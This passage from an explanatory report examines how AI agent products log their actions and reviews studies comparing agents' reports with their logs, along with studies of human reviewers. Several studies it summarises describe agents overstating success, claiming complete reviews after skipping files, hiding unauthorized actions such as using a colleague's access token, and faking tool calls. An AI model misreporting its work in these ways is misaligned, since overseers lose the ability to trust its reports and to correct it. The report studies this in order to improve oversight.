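### Who was speaking?

The internal post about transcripts also announced that Meta had "added a human agent layer for calls to get completed". Muse could hand a request to a contractor, who placed the call. Koebler could not establish how often this happened. According to The Business Times, Meta switched the feature on for half of its employees and let them opt out. A Meta vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate from an unspecified level for AI calls to between 95 and 98 percent.

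Some employees objected to sharing private information with a call centre. One described a tester who learned only after the call that the caller had been human, and who worried about what they had told Muse when they thought it was making the call. A note added to the record after the call would have been accurate, but it would not have helped the tester keep the information private, because the contractor already had it.

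Neither Koebler nor the Reuters report states whether the transcript or the summary identified the caller. A sentence such as "I called your cable company and asked for a lower price" could describe a call made by Muse, by a contractor, or by one and then the other. Accountability depends on knowing which, because a false promise by the AI may call for a change to the model or to the user's instructions, while somebody has to speak to a contractor who made one. One extra field would be enough to label each stretch of the call "AI" or "human" and record the time of any handover.

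In one case the transcript did lead to consequences. An employee had asked Muse to phone his internet and cable provider and negotiate his bill. He reported that the transcript showed the human caller making a racist reference. The vice-president apologised and promised that the contractor would do no further work on Meta projects. She acknowledged that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and said that Meta had rolled the feature back for now.

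A summary of the same call might well have given only the new price, while the transcript included details a busy reader would not have known to ask for. But this reader was a Meta employee who could complain on an internal message board, where a vice-president answered him. A paying subscriber would have had to complain some other way. The Reuters report mentions no apology to the person at the cable company.

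Meta's spokesperson said that the company would release the feature only "with the proper disclosures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, points out that the spokesperson did not specify what those would be or who would get them. The user needs to know about a human caller before she shares her medical history, and the business needs to know at the start of the call, when it decides whether to stay on the line. A label in the user's transcript doesn't inform the business. Engadget's report on the November release doesn't mention human callers, so it is unclear from that report whether Meta has brought them back.

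### What dots and Duet leave behind

OpenAI introduced its personal assistants, called dots, at the end of September 2026. Users could open a dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it was doing, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. This is more useful to someone who is already suspicious than to someone who left the dot to work while they went to a meeting.

A later update added an activity view. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, it shows what the dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished, and lets the user stop tasks. The view of work in progress covers ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A stop button could have ended Faff's calls to the courier, but Sanjeed would have needed a reason to press it, and an entry that read "booking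 a courier" would have looked the same after one call as after twenty.

Dots also do some unrequested work, which OpenAI calls proactive research and restricts to reading connected sources and saving private notes. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the tools for this research cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. Neither the user's own rules nor the dot can override those limits. They protect third parties better than a record would, because they block direct messages instead of reporting them after they are sent.

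The notes are harder to supervise. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories. If a dot misread a colleague's email and noted that the colleague had agreed to work on Sunday, the user could not look up the note and might discover the error only when the dot acted on it, perhaps by putting the colleague on the rota. If a report relied on the note, the user could not open that source to check the report.

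Deletion is also crude. Search Engine Journal reports that resetting a dot erases its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks together. After the later update, Engadget found that users still could not delete individual memories, and that deleting a dot does not remove what ChatGPT has saved separately. To remove one fact about a neighbour, a user must therefore also erase the conversations in which the dot reported on its work.

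A dot can text only its own user, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026). OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy her dot into a discussion about dates. Everyone in that discussion would have the same emails. If someone emailed only the dot, the user would depend on it to tell her about the message.

Anthropic's Claude Duet does similar work from a cloud computer and began as a research preview for US subscribers on a waitlist. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes a task list where users can review progress and give instructions while Duet works. Duet keeps its conversation history until the user deletes it and its memory until the user resets it. Disconnecting an app stops new access but does not remove what Duet has already saved in its memory from that app. The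 article does not mention a separate log of the messages Duet has sent.

A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, checks Duet's outgoing messages for sensitive information. Duet needs the user's explicit consent to send health details, though an instruction to send them can count as consent. If Maria had used Duet to email the clinic, the classifier should have stopped the sentence about her psychiatrist, but Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may miss some cases. After a block, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Maria would benefit from knowing about the blocked version too, because an assistant that tried to disclose her diagnosis once may try again in another way.

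### Approval before sending

Duet asks for approval before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information. The request shows the action, the destination, the recipients and the content. The user can therefore read and change a message before anyone else sees it, which no activity summary allows.

But the user reads only the assistant's side. When she approves the message "Could you move me to Friday?", she doesn't yet know about the clinic's $60 fee, which comes up in the reply. By email this need not matter, because the assistant can ask her about the fee in a second request and the clinic can wait a few hours for an answer. On the phone, the receptionist is waiting. The user can approve the purpose of a call and perhaps a spending limit, but after that the assistant talks without her, and she has to rely on the transcript.

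The products also differ in which messages need approval. Meta states that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions "like sending an email". Duet requires approval for potentially sensitive messages, so presumably some others go out without a check. OpenAI's workspace agents by default require human approval for any action that changes something in another system, but the agent's builder can change this. A supplier who receives an unapproved email from such an agent has no way of knowing that the builder relaxed the rule.

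A user who means to approve a single message can also give permission for many. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Matt Robb, a YouTuber, asked Muse to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a template message that included his home address as the pickup point. Robb believed Muse would check with him again before sending the address to anyone, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and Muse sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer". He first accused the assistant of acting without permission, but later explained that he had given permission.

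A review after the first message would have been more useful to Robb than the approval. If he had been notified that Muse had just given his address to a stranger, he could have stopped it from giving the address to all the others.

In another case, the user and the company never agreed on what the user had permitted. Jason Aten, a columnist, found that Muse's Mac app had read his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly refused access. A Meta executive replied that message syncing is opt-in, implying that Aten had switched it on. A time-stamped record of his choice and the on-screen wording could have settled the matter, but Engadget's account mentions no such record. Meta has promised an audit trail of everything Muse has done, but this may not include what the user clicked.

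Anthropic warns that too many approval requests "teach people to tap through them", and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks. OpenAI has made dots less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. For correspondence, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* instead recommends that the user approve the exact wording and recipients of every message, and that approval of one message not cover later ones. That rule would have saved Robb. But someone whose assistant sends forty emails a day would get forty requests, and she may have stopped reading them by the thirtieth.

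As assistants ask for approval less often, users learn of more messages only from the activity record. The record is still needed when the user approves a message. If Maria approved the exact words of an email that misled the clinic, her position is different than if her assistant wrote it under a permission she gave in the spring. To show the difference later, the provider would have to keep the approval request and her answer with the message. Help Net Security does not report whether Anthropic keeps them.

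### When customers are the third parties

With Meta Business Agent, the third party usually starts the conversation. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) reports that more than one million businesses use it on WhatsApp and Messenger. The agent answers customers' questions, books appointments and closes sales, and the business decides when an employee should step in.

Meta offers business owners a morning briefing on the chats they missed overnight, initially for a limited number of businesses. A bakery's agent might promise a customer at eleven at night that a cake will be ready by noon. If the owner reads about it at seven, she can bake the cake or apologise. If the agent had sold the last cake to two customers, she would find out only after both believed it was theirs.

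A briefing on many chats can show the owner that twelve customers asked about the same closed road, yet omit one customer's mention of a nut allergy. Meta promises "insights" on the threads but does not list what the briefing must include. An owner with a dozen chats can read them all, but one with several hundred will depend on what the briefing includes.

Meta labels AI-written replies, so when an employee takes over a chat, anyone who reads the thread later can tell which replies came from the AI. Neither news report describes an equivalent for Meta's contractors on the phone. The customer can reread the chat but doesn't see the briefing. If her question about a refund appears in the briefing as a request for one, she will find out only from the owner's answer.

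### The products side by side

In the table, "undocumented" means that the company pages and news reports discussed above do not contain the answer. The company may still keep the record or explain it elsewhere.

| Product | What it records | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What the third party is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Trigger, actions, optional reasoning, title, AI summary, status, application, start time | Agent manager and Microsoft 365 administrators; ordinary users see their own sessions at most | Undocumented | Undocumented |
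| OpenAI workspace agents | Runs, the agent's own messages, requests to apps, use of memory; incoming words undocumented | The organisation's administrators and its compliance systems | Depends on the organisation's plan and settings | Undocumented |
| Muse, phone calls | Transcript and summary; whether they identify a human caller is undocumented | The user; others undocumented | Undocumented | In one shared call, that Muse was calling for the user and transcribing, but not explicitly that it was an AI |
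| Muse, other tasks | A "complete audit trail"; its fields are undocumented | The user; others undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| OpenAI dots | Current, watched and finished tasks; conversations; memories that the user cannot view | The user, except for the memories | A reset deletes conversations and memories; otherwise undocumented | Undocumented |
| Claude Duet | Task list, conversation history and memory; storage of approval requests undocumented | The user; others undocumented | History until the user deletes it, memory until she resets it | Undocumented |
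| Google's calling features | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Meta Business Agent | The chat itself; a morning briefing for some businesses | Customer, business and Meta for the chat; the business for the briefing | Undocumented | A label on replies written by AI |

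## Studies that compare agents' reports with their logs

Product documentation can show that a summary exists, but checking whether it agrees with the log requires comparing the two. Several research groups did this in 2026, mostly with coding agents.

### Matching claims to actions

The studies share a basic method. Researchers split the report into separate claims and look in the log for the action behind each one. They then count the claims that the log doesn't support and the logged actions that the report leaves out.

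One sentence can contain several claims. *FECT* (2025), which deals with AI-generated statements about contact-centre calls, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. A transcript might support the first three even if she was actually annoyed about the price.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission for a single session as

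Omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

The omission score is the share of log entries that a summary doesn't draw on. It gives every entry the same weight, so a summary can score well while leaving out important facts. In the invented example of the assistant's call to the clinic for Maria, the log has eleven entries. The misleading two-sentence summary draws on two of them, so its omission score is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. The better summary, which includes the fee and the psychiatrist, draws on five and scores 0.55. Neither contains an unsupported claim. A third summary could tell Maria that the assistant received her instruction, read her calendar, phoned the clinic, introduced itself, got the Friday slot and updated the calendar. It would cover six entries and score 0.45, the best of the three, without mentioning the fee or the psychiatrist.

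### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of developers working with coding agents in their own projects. A language model extracted the claims. If a claim named a file or command, fixed rules matched it to the log, and a model handled most of the other claims. Mean omission was 0.906 and median omission was 0.949.

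Much of this omission was unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. For a session and report of those sizes, the omission rate is at least 0.93 however honest the agent is.

The average omission rate is a poor measure of the omissions that a reader would have acted on. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 (0.3 percent) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Even if the reports had left out all of them, the omission rate would hardly have changed. The paper gives no separate omission rate for these commands, although it is probably the figure an administrator would most want. In a conversation, the equivalents are payments, promises and disclosures, which are also few and hard to take back.

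High omission is a weak warning sign of problems. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. An administrator who looked more closely at unusually sparse reports would find few extra problems.

On average, agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, the order of steps implied by its report resembled the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more that order resembled the plan instead (the correlation was 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that this result concerns the order of steps and does not show that the reported outcomes were false. It is still a problem for oversight, because a report that resembles the plan will reassure a reader who remembers the plan, even though the agent did something different.

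They also tried to count unsupported claims by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36 percent. Agreement was so poor (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.185) that they draw no conclusion from the model's overall count. In one of the hand-checked examples, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any. In another, an agent said it had created a request to merge its code, when it had only looked at existing material.

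### Claims to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) chose a claim that is easier to check against a log, namely that the agent had looked at the files it was asked to review. They gave twelve models five tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files fitted into each model's working context, and the researchers asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

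The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if a single line unique to that file appeared in its tool results. Even so, 774 of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file completely. A judging model compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had touched. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs, the report claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs.

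| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
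| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

The row for Grok shows why checking for false statements is not enough. Grok falsely claimed a complete review in only eight runs, fewer than any other model, but in 54 runs it let the reader assume that the review was complete. Maria's summary, which was misleading although both its sentences were true, belongs in the same column as those 54 runs.

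Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 77 percent, but their readers knew that somebody still had to look at the rest. Readers who were told that everything had been checked had no reason to look further.

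In a further experiment, the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the review to subagents, which are AI agents working for the main one. With subagents, more of the runs covered every file. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent were misleading, depending on the model. A personal assistant that hands a phone call to a subagent likewise has to report on a conversation it did not conduct. In a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

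These rates are not estimates for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have skewed the comparison between companies. A safer conclusion is that a long, tedious but feasible task can produce the behaviour even when nobody has broken a tool, hidden a file or told the agent to conceal anything.

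### Errors in everyday reports

The best figure for everyday work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. The researchers compared 435 reports from a random sample of SWE-chat with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent, and three or more in 57. They marked a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it plainly went further than the records. The absence of a test was not enough.

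They sorted the errors by type using a different set of 339 claims, which users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The examples in the last column of the table are invented to show what each type of error might look like after a phone call.

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example from coding | After a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project | "Booked", although the clinic had only taken a message |
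| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Fourteen pending to-do items, although the folder contained ten | A fee of $16, although the receptionist said $60 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A guess about why the audio was silent, stated as the cause | "They are fully booked", although nobody gave a reason |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version reported as healthy because the old one had passed its check | One branch's promise credited to another branch |

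The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims fall under two types. The shares may be quite different for errors that nobody caught, since every claim in this set came from an error that a user had noticed.

False claims can appear alongside real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before sending the result to the wrong place. A reader who spot-checked the tests would have seen that they passed and might have checked nothing else. An assistant that phoned the right clinic, asked for the right day and left a message would pass a similar spot check, because the call is in the log.

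After a user objected, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes. The agent with the misdirected changes eventually sent them to the right place. When an agent has talked to another person, a correction may also involve that person, who may since have given the slot to someone else. No study here has measured that added burden.

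The same researchers tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do the comparison automatically. When they gave it the log and asked it only to find unfaithful claims in the report, it caught 60 percent of them. When they guided it with their list of error types, it caught 87 percent, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The failed check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore doesn't rule out automatic comparison, but it means that a company should test its checker against human judgement before relying on it.

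### A definition of false completion

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, give the most compact definition of a false report. They make two yes-or-no judgements. The first, φ_exec, is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if it does not. The second, φ_report, is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is false when

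φ_exec < φ_report

that is, when the log gives 0 and the report gives 1. An honest report of failure is faithful, because both values are 0. The definition ignores the opposite mistake, in which an agent finishes the task and fails to claim it.

False completion reports include those that don't disclose a substitute for the requested action. Suppose Maria had told her assistant to ask the clinic about its holiday hours, and it copied them from an old web page instead. "The clinic is open on Monday" would be a false completion report even if the clinic was open that day, because Maria would believe the assistant had asked. If the assistant said where it had found the hours, the report would be faithful.

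But the definition doesn't cover side effects. In the physiotherapy call, the assistant moved the appointment and said so. Maria had given no instructions about fees or about what it could tell the receptionist, so both values are 1 and the misleading summary passes. Tests built on this definition can show that an assistant did what it was asked, but not that it reported what else it did.

### Attempts to get better reports

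Training is one possible remedy. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that current training rewards a convincing report more reliably than finished work. They recount that when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company responded with training on impossible tasks that rewarded honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

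Instructions are easier to use and, in simple cases, very effective. In the benchmark *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a tool visibly fails and the model must then write a report. Human annotators read 3,600 responses from six models. Without an instruction about transparency, 22.8 percent falsely reported success. An instruction to be transparent cut this to 9.3 percent, and an "evidence contract", which makes the model set out the evidence for its report in a fixed structure, cut it to 0.8 percent. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in two small models when they replaced a neutral prompt with one asking for failures and limitations. The rate of false completion reports fell from 58 to 38 percent in Gemma3-12B and from 74 to 33 percent in Qwen3-8B.

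In those tests, the agent mostly had to admit that something had not worked. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) examines a harder admission, that the agent had done something it had no permission to do, such as shutting down another team's computers. The agents worked with simulated tools and had already taken the unauthorized action before they reported. The paper compares four ways of getting the final report: a neutral request, a reminder, the true activity log inserted beforehand, and an evidence contract with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The main text discusses the log and the contract but gives no result for the reminder.

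Giving agents their own logs before asking for a summary reduced false reports only slightly. Among agents that had asked for permission after acting, as if they hadn't yet acted, the share of false reports fell from 80 to 71 percent. If forgetting had been the main problem, an accurate log should have helped more. A company therefore can't expect honest summaries merely because it shows the assistant its log first.

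The contract's effect depended on the model. With the contract, false reports fell from 80 to 31 percent in Muse Glimmer (an open-weight model, not the Muse phone assistant) and from 58 to 47 percent in Qwen3.8, though the Qwen3.8 result comes from just 36 episodes. The rate hardly changed in Gemma 4 and rose from 16 to 42 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

One episode suggests how this can happen. The gpt-oss agent had used a colleague's personal access token to export sales figures. When asked neutrally, it reported the export but didn't mention the token. The contract required it to fill in a field for limitations, where it wrote, "None of the steps encountered policy-violations or errors."

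This is a valid objection to compulsory fields. If an agent wrongly enters "none" under "personal data disclosed", software that compares the form with the log can detect the error. But an administrator who reads only the form is worse off than if the field were blank, because she now has an explicit assurance that no personal data was disclosed. Compulsory fields should therefore come with an automatic check against the log, or at least a label showing that the form has not been checked.

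It would also be rash to rely on the contract for Muse Glimmer. When Fayyazi and colleagues tried it on longer episodes, where the false reports took other forms, candid reports rose from 19 to 45 percent of violations, but false ones fell only from 31 to 29 percent. A model labelled the reports, and about nine in ten of those it marked as false were in fact false. The labels are therefore accurate enough to support the large differences but not the small ones.

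### Machine summaries of human conversations

AI summaries of conversations between people are the closest measured equivalent to an assistant's account of a phone call. Medicine has the most data, because many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *One note in three* (2026) reviews earlier tests of these products. In one, junior doctors read scripted consultations into two commercial scribes, and reviewers classified the 127 errors they found. Omissions made up 83 percent of the errors for one product and 54 percent for the other. In another test, with 14 simulated consultations on five platforms, omissions made up 76 percent of the errors. For ChatGPT-4, working from transcripts, the figure was 86 percent.

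These figures are shares of all errors, so they don't show how often a note is wrong. A pilot with real patients comes closer to measuring that. Doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18 percent. *One note in three* points out that reviewers in these comparisons applied their own thresholds for what a note ought to contain, and that the studies don't report how much those thresholds affected the counts. A high count could therefore reflect strict reviewing or inaccurate notes.

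The scribes' errors were very different from those of the coding agents, which most often overstated their success. Part of the difference arises because the coding taxonomy classifies only claims the agent made, so it can't capture omissions. An assistant that phones a clinic is likely both to overstate its success and to leave things out, and a test that checks for only one of these errors will make it seem more reliable than it is.

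Error rates can also look small because of the unit of measurement. *Human-Centered AI in Multidisciplinary Medical Discussions* (2025) examined AI summaries of simulated patient cases and reports that on average 3.62 percent of the words and word parts were inaccurate, and 0.49 percent harmfully so. One wrong word in Maria's misleading 17-word summary would give a rate of about 6 percent, whether the error was a misspelling of "physiotherapy" or "Friday" in place of "Thursday".

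Customer support is closer to an assistant's work because the conversations contain promises. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), reviewers are asked whether the summary correctly conveys what the employee promised the customer. That is the right question for an assistant that can commit its administrator to a refund. But reviewers can answer "N/A" if the summary doesn't mention a promise, so leaving one out doesn't count as an error on this question.

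A summary can also fill a gap with something plausible. *FECT* describes a case where the only recording was a voicemail. When asked why the customer had called, the model said the call was about the management system, which the voicemail did not support. An assistant that reached a clinic's voicemail could make the same mistake about what the clinic wanted. In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, an AI shopkeeper invented an entire conversation.

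None of these studies measures how accurately an assistant summarises its own dealings with third parties. The scribe summarises a conversation between two other people and makes no commitments of its own. An assistant that has just accepted an unapproved fee has to report on its own decision, and the results from *The Agent Knew* give some reason to expect that report to be less accurate. But a short call about one appointment is much easier to summarise than a medical consultation. The error rate for such calls could be well above or well below any of the figures here.

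### From a coding log to a phone call

A mismatch between report and log does not show why the agent wrote what it did. Smyth and colleagues chose their criterion so that nobody would have to guess at intent, and Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for the same reason. Fayyazi and colleagues go further and call the false reports in their tests knowing, because the facts were in the agent's context and it still reported falsehoods when shown the log. This is good evidence that the agent had the information, but weaker evidence that it meant to mislead anyone. The difference should matter to the provider, even if a customer who was promised a refund in error does not care, because a better form can help an assistant that overlooks things but may do nothing about one that conceals them.

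The comparison also relies on the log being accurate. This is usually a fair assumption for a coding agent, because the log contains the command itself, but the log of a phone call is a transcript made by speech recognition. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), call-centre employees describe transcripts that broke up phone numbers and stopped capturing long calls after a certain point. If the transcript of Maria's call had stopped before the receptionist mentioned the fee, a check against it would have marked the honest summary as unsupported and passed the misleading one.

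Agents can interfere with logs too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Comparing reports with logs is therefore reliable only to the extent that the software keeping the log is separate from the agent.

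Even a complete and accurate log needs interpretation. In one coding session, an agent reported that an installation had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because such installations normally create that file, but the automatic detector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file existed. Conversations also involve many such inferences. If a receptionist says "See you Friday, then", most people would consider the appointment confirmed, but a strict checker might not.

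The coding results are hard to apply to assistants that deal with third parties, mainly because of the unit of counting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. An assistant that makes calls through a single tool would log a whole call to a clinic as one action. The report "I called the clinic" would then have an omission score of zero, even though it leaves out any fee or disclosure. To get a useful measure, researchers would first have to divide the transcript into promises, payments, disclosures and objections, and count those.

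Researchers could adapt the planted-defect approach by having assistants phone actors who follow a script containing a late fee, a question about a private matter, a vague "I'll check" and a request not to be called again. The script would determine in advance what a good summary has to mention, so researchers would not need to decide afterwards which omissions mattered. A recording made outside the assistant's control would show what it had said.

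## Studies of the people who read the records

An administrator can still catch a misleading summary if she reads it closely and knows what to look for. In 2026 several research groups tested how well people check agents' work, mostly with agents that search the web or write code. Most of the tests asked participants whether an answer was right, a question that is easy to score.

### Reading the steps

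*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. Before the final answer, Magentic-UI displays a trace containing the agent's plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

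In the first study, participants used the agent to run three errands at once. It had to put a pizza in an online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Although participants could correct the agent or try again, the result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium savings.

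In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three new items in the cart and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

Many participants focused on the final answer, and some opened the steps only if the answer seemed odd. This saves time when errors produce strange answers. But "Friday at 2 p.m." doesn't look strange, so if Maria read this way, she would never find the fee in the log of her call to the clinic. Other participants noticed a warning sign but ignored it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

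### Three shorter summaries

The second study tested whether a shorter account would help. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and kept the full trace available beside them:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary was a short text with phrases linked to screenshots.
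- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one met, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants used each kind of summary on a different set of three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Most of the steps in Maria's call would also look reasonable in a flowchart.

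For conversations, the list of assumptions is the most promising part of these designs. The checklist of requirements comes from the original request, so Maria's would have contained "appointment moved to Friday" and "calendar updated", both ticked, but nothing about a fee. The list of assumptions covers hard-to-predict decisions the agent makes along the way, so it could have included "assumed that you would pay $60". As with compulsory fields, this works only if the assistant recognises that the decision matters.

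### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, linking each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those whose status was unknown, and a red cross those the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

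Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (73 percent) with the original trace and 37 (77 percent) with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one would not have helped an administrator find more mistakes. The whole gain came from accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the original trace.

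The new interface did seem to save time. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the original trace. Participants' average confidence also rose, from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. The increase was largest among those who accepted a wrong answer, whose confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82.

All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report them as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

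| Difference with the new interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The study therefore can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy or establish that the time saving is real. Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, but it barely does so and is based on eleven missed errors with each interface.

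The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own trace, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, which made a self-report look like the result of an inspection. Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

The results for the two interfaces may have evened out because many participants redid the task in the browser, which nobody can do with a phone call.

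### Evidence that readers can reopen

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, describe a system that lets people check an answer on the web pages it came from. They first examined the logs of 96 web tasks and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly detours, failed attempts and navigation. HANSEL picks out the useful part in four stages:

1. Software converts the log into a uniform sequence of steps. Each step contains what the agent saw, its stated reasoning, its action and the web address.
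2. The software groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
3. A language model receives the user's question, the agent's answer and the grouped log. It selects the pages and passages that support the answer and drops abandoned plans and blocked pages.
4. The interface opens the selected pages live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the passages in red.

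In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in nearby Highland Park. The reader can see the wrong place name in the search box and correct it there without losing the price and student filters. The selection of pages is good but incomplete. Compared with human labels, 80 percent of the selected pages were relevant, and the selection included 86 percent of the relevant pages.

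Fourteen participants then checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four of them, and for the other four they had the answer with links to its sources. The step-by-step log was available in both conditions. Participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than deciding whether the agent's answer was right. The table compares the results with those from Magentic-UI. Its counts are calculated from the published averages and percentages.

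| | Magentic-UI, original trace | Magentic-UI, new interface | Answer with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (in the HANSEL study, corrected) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

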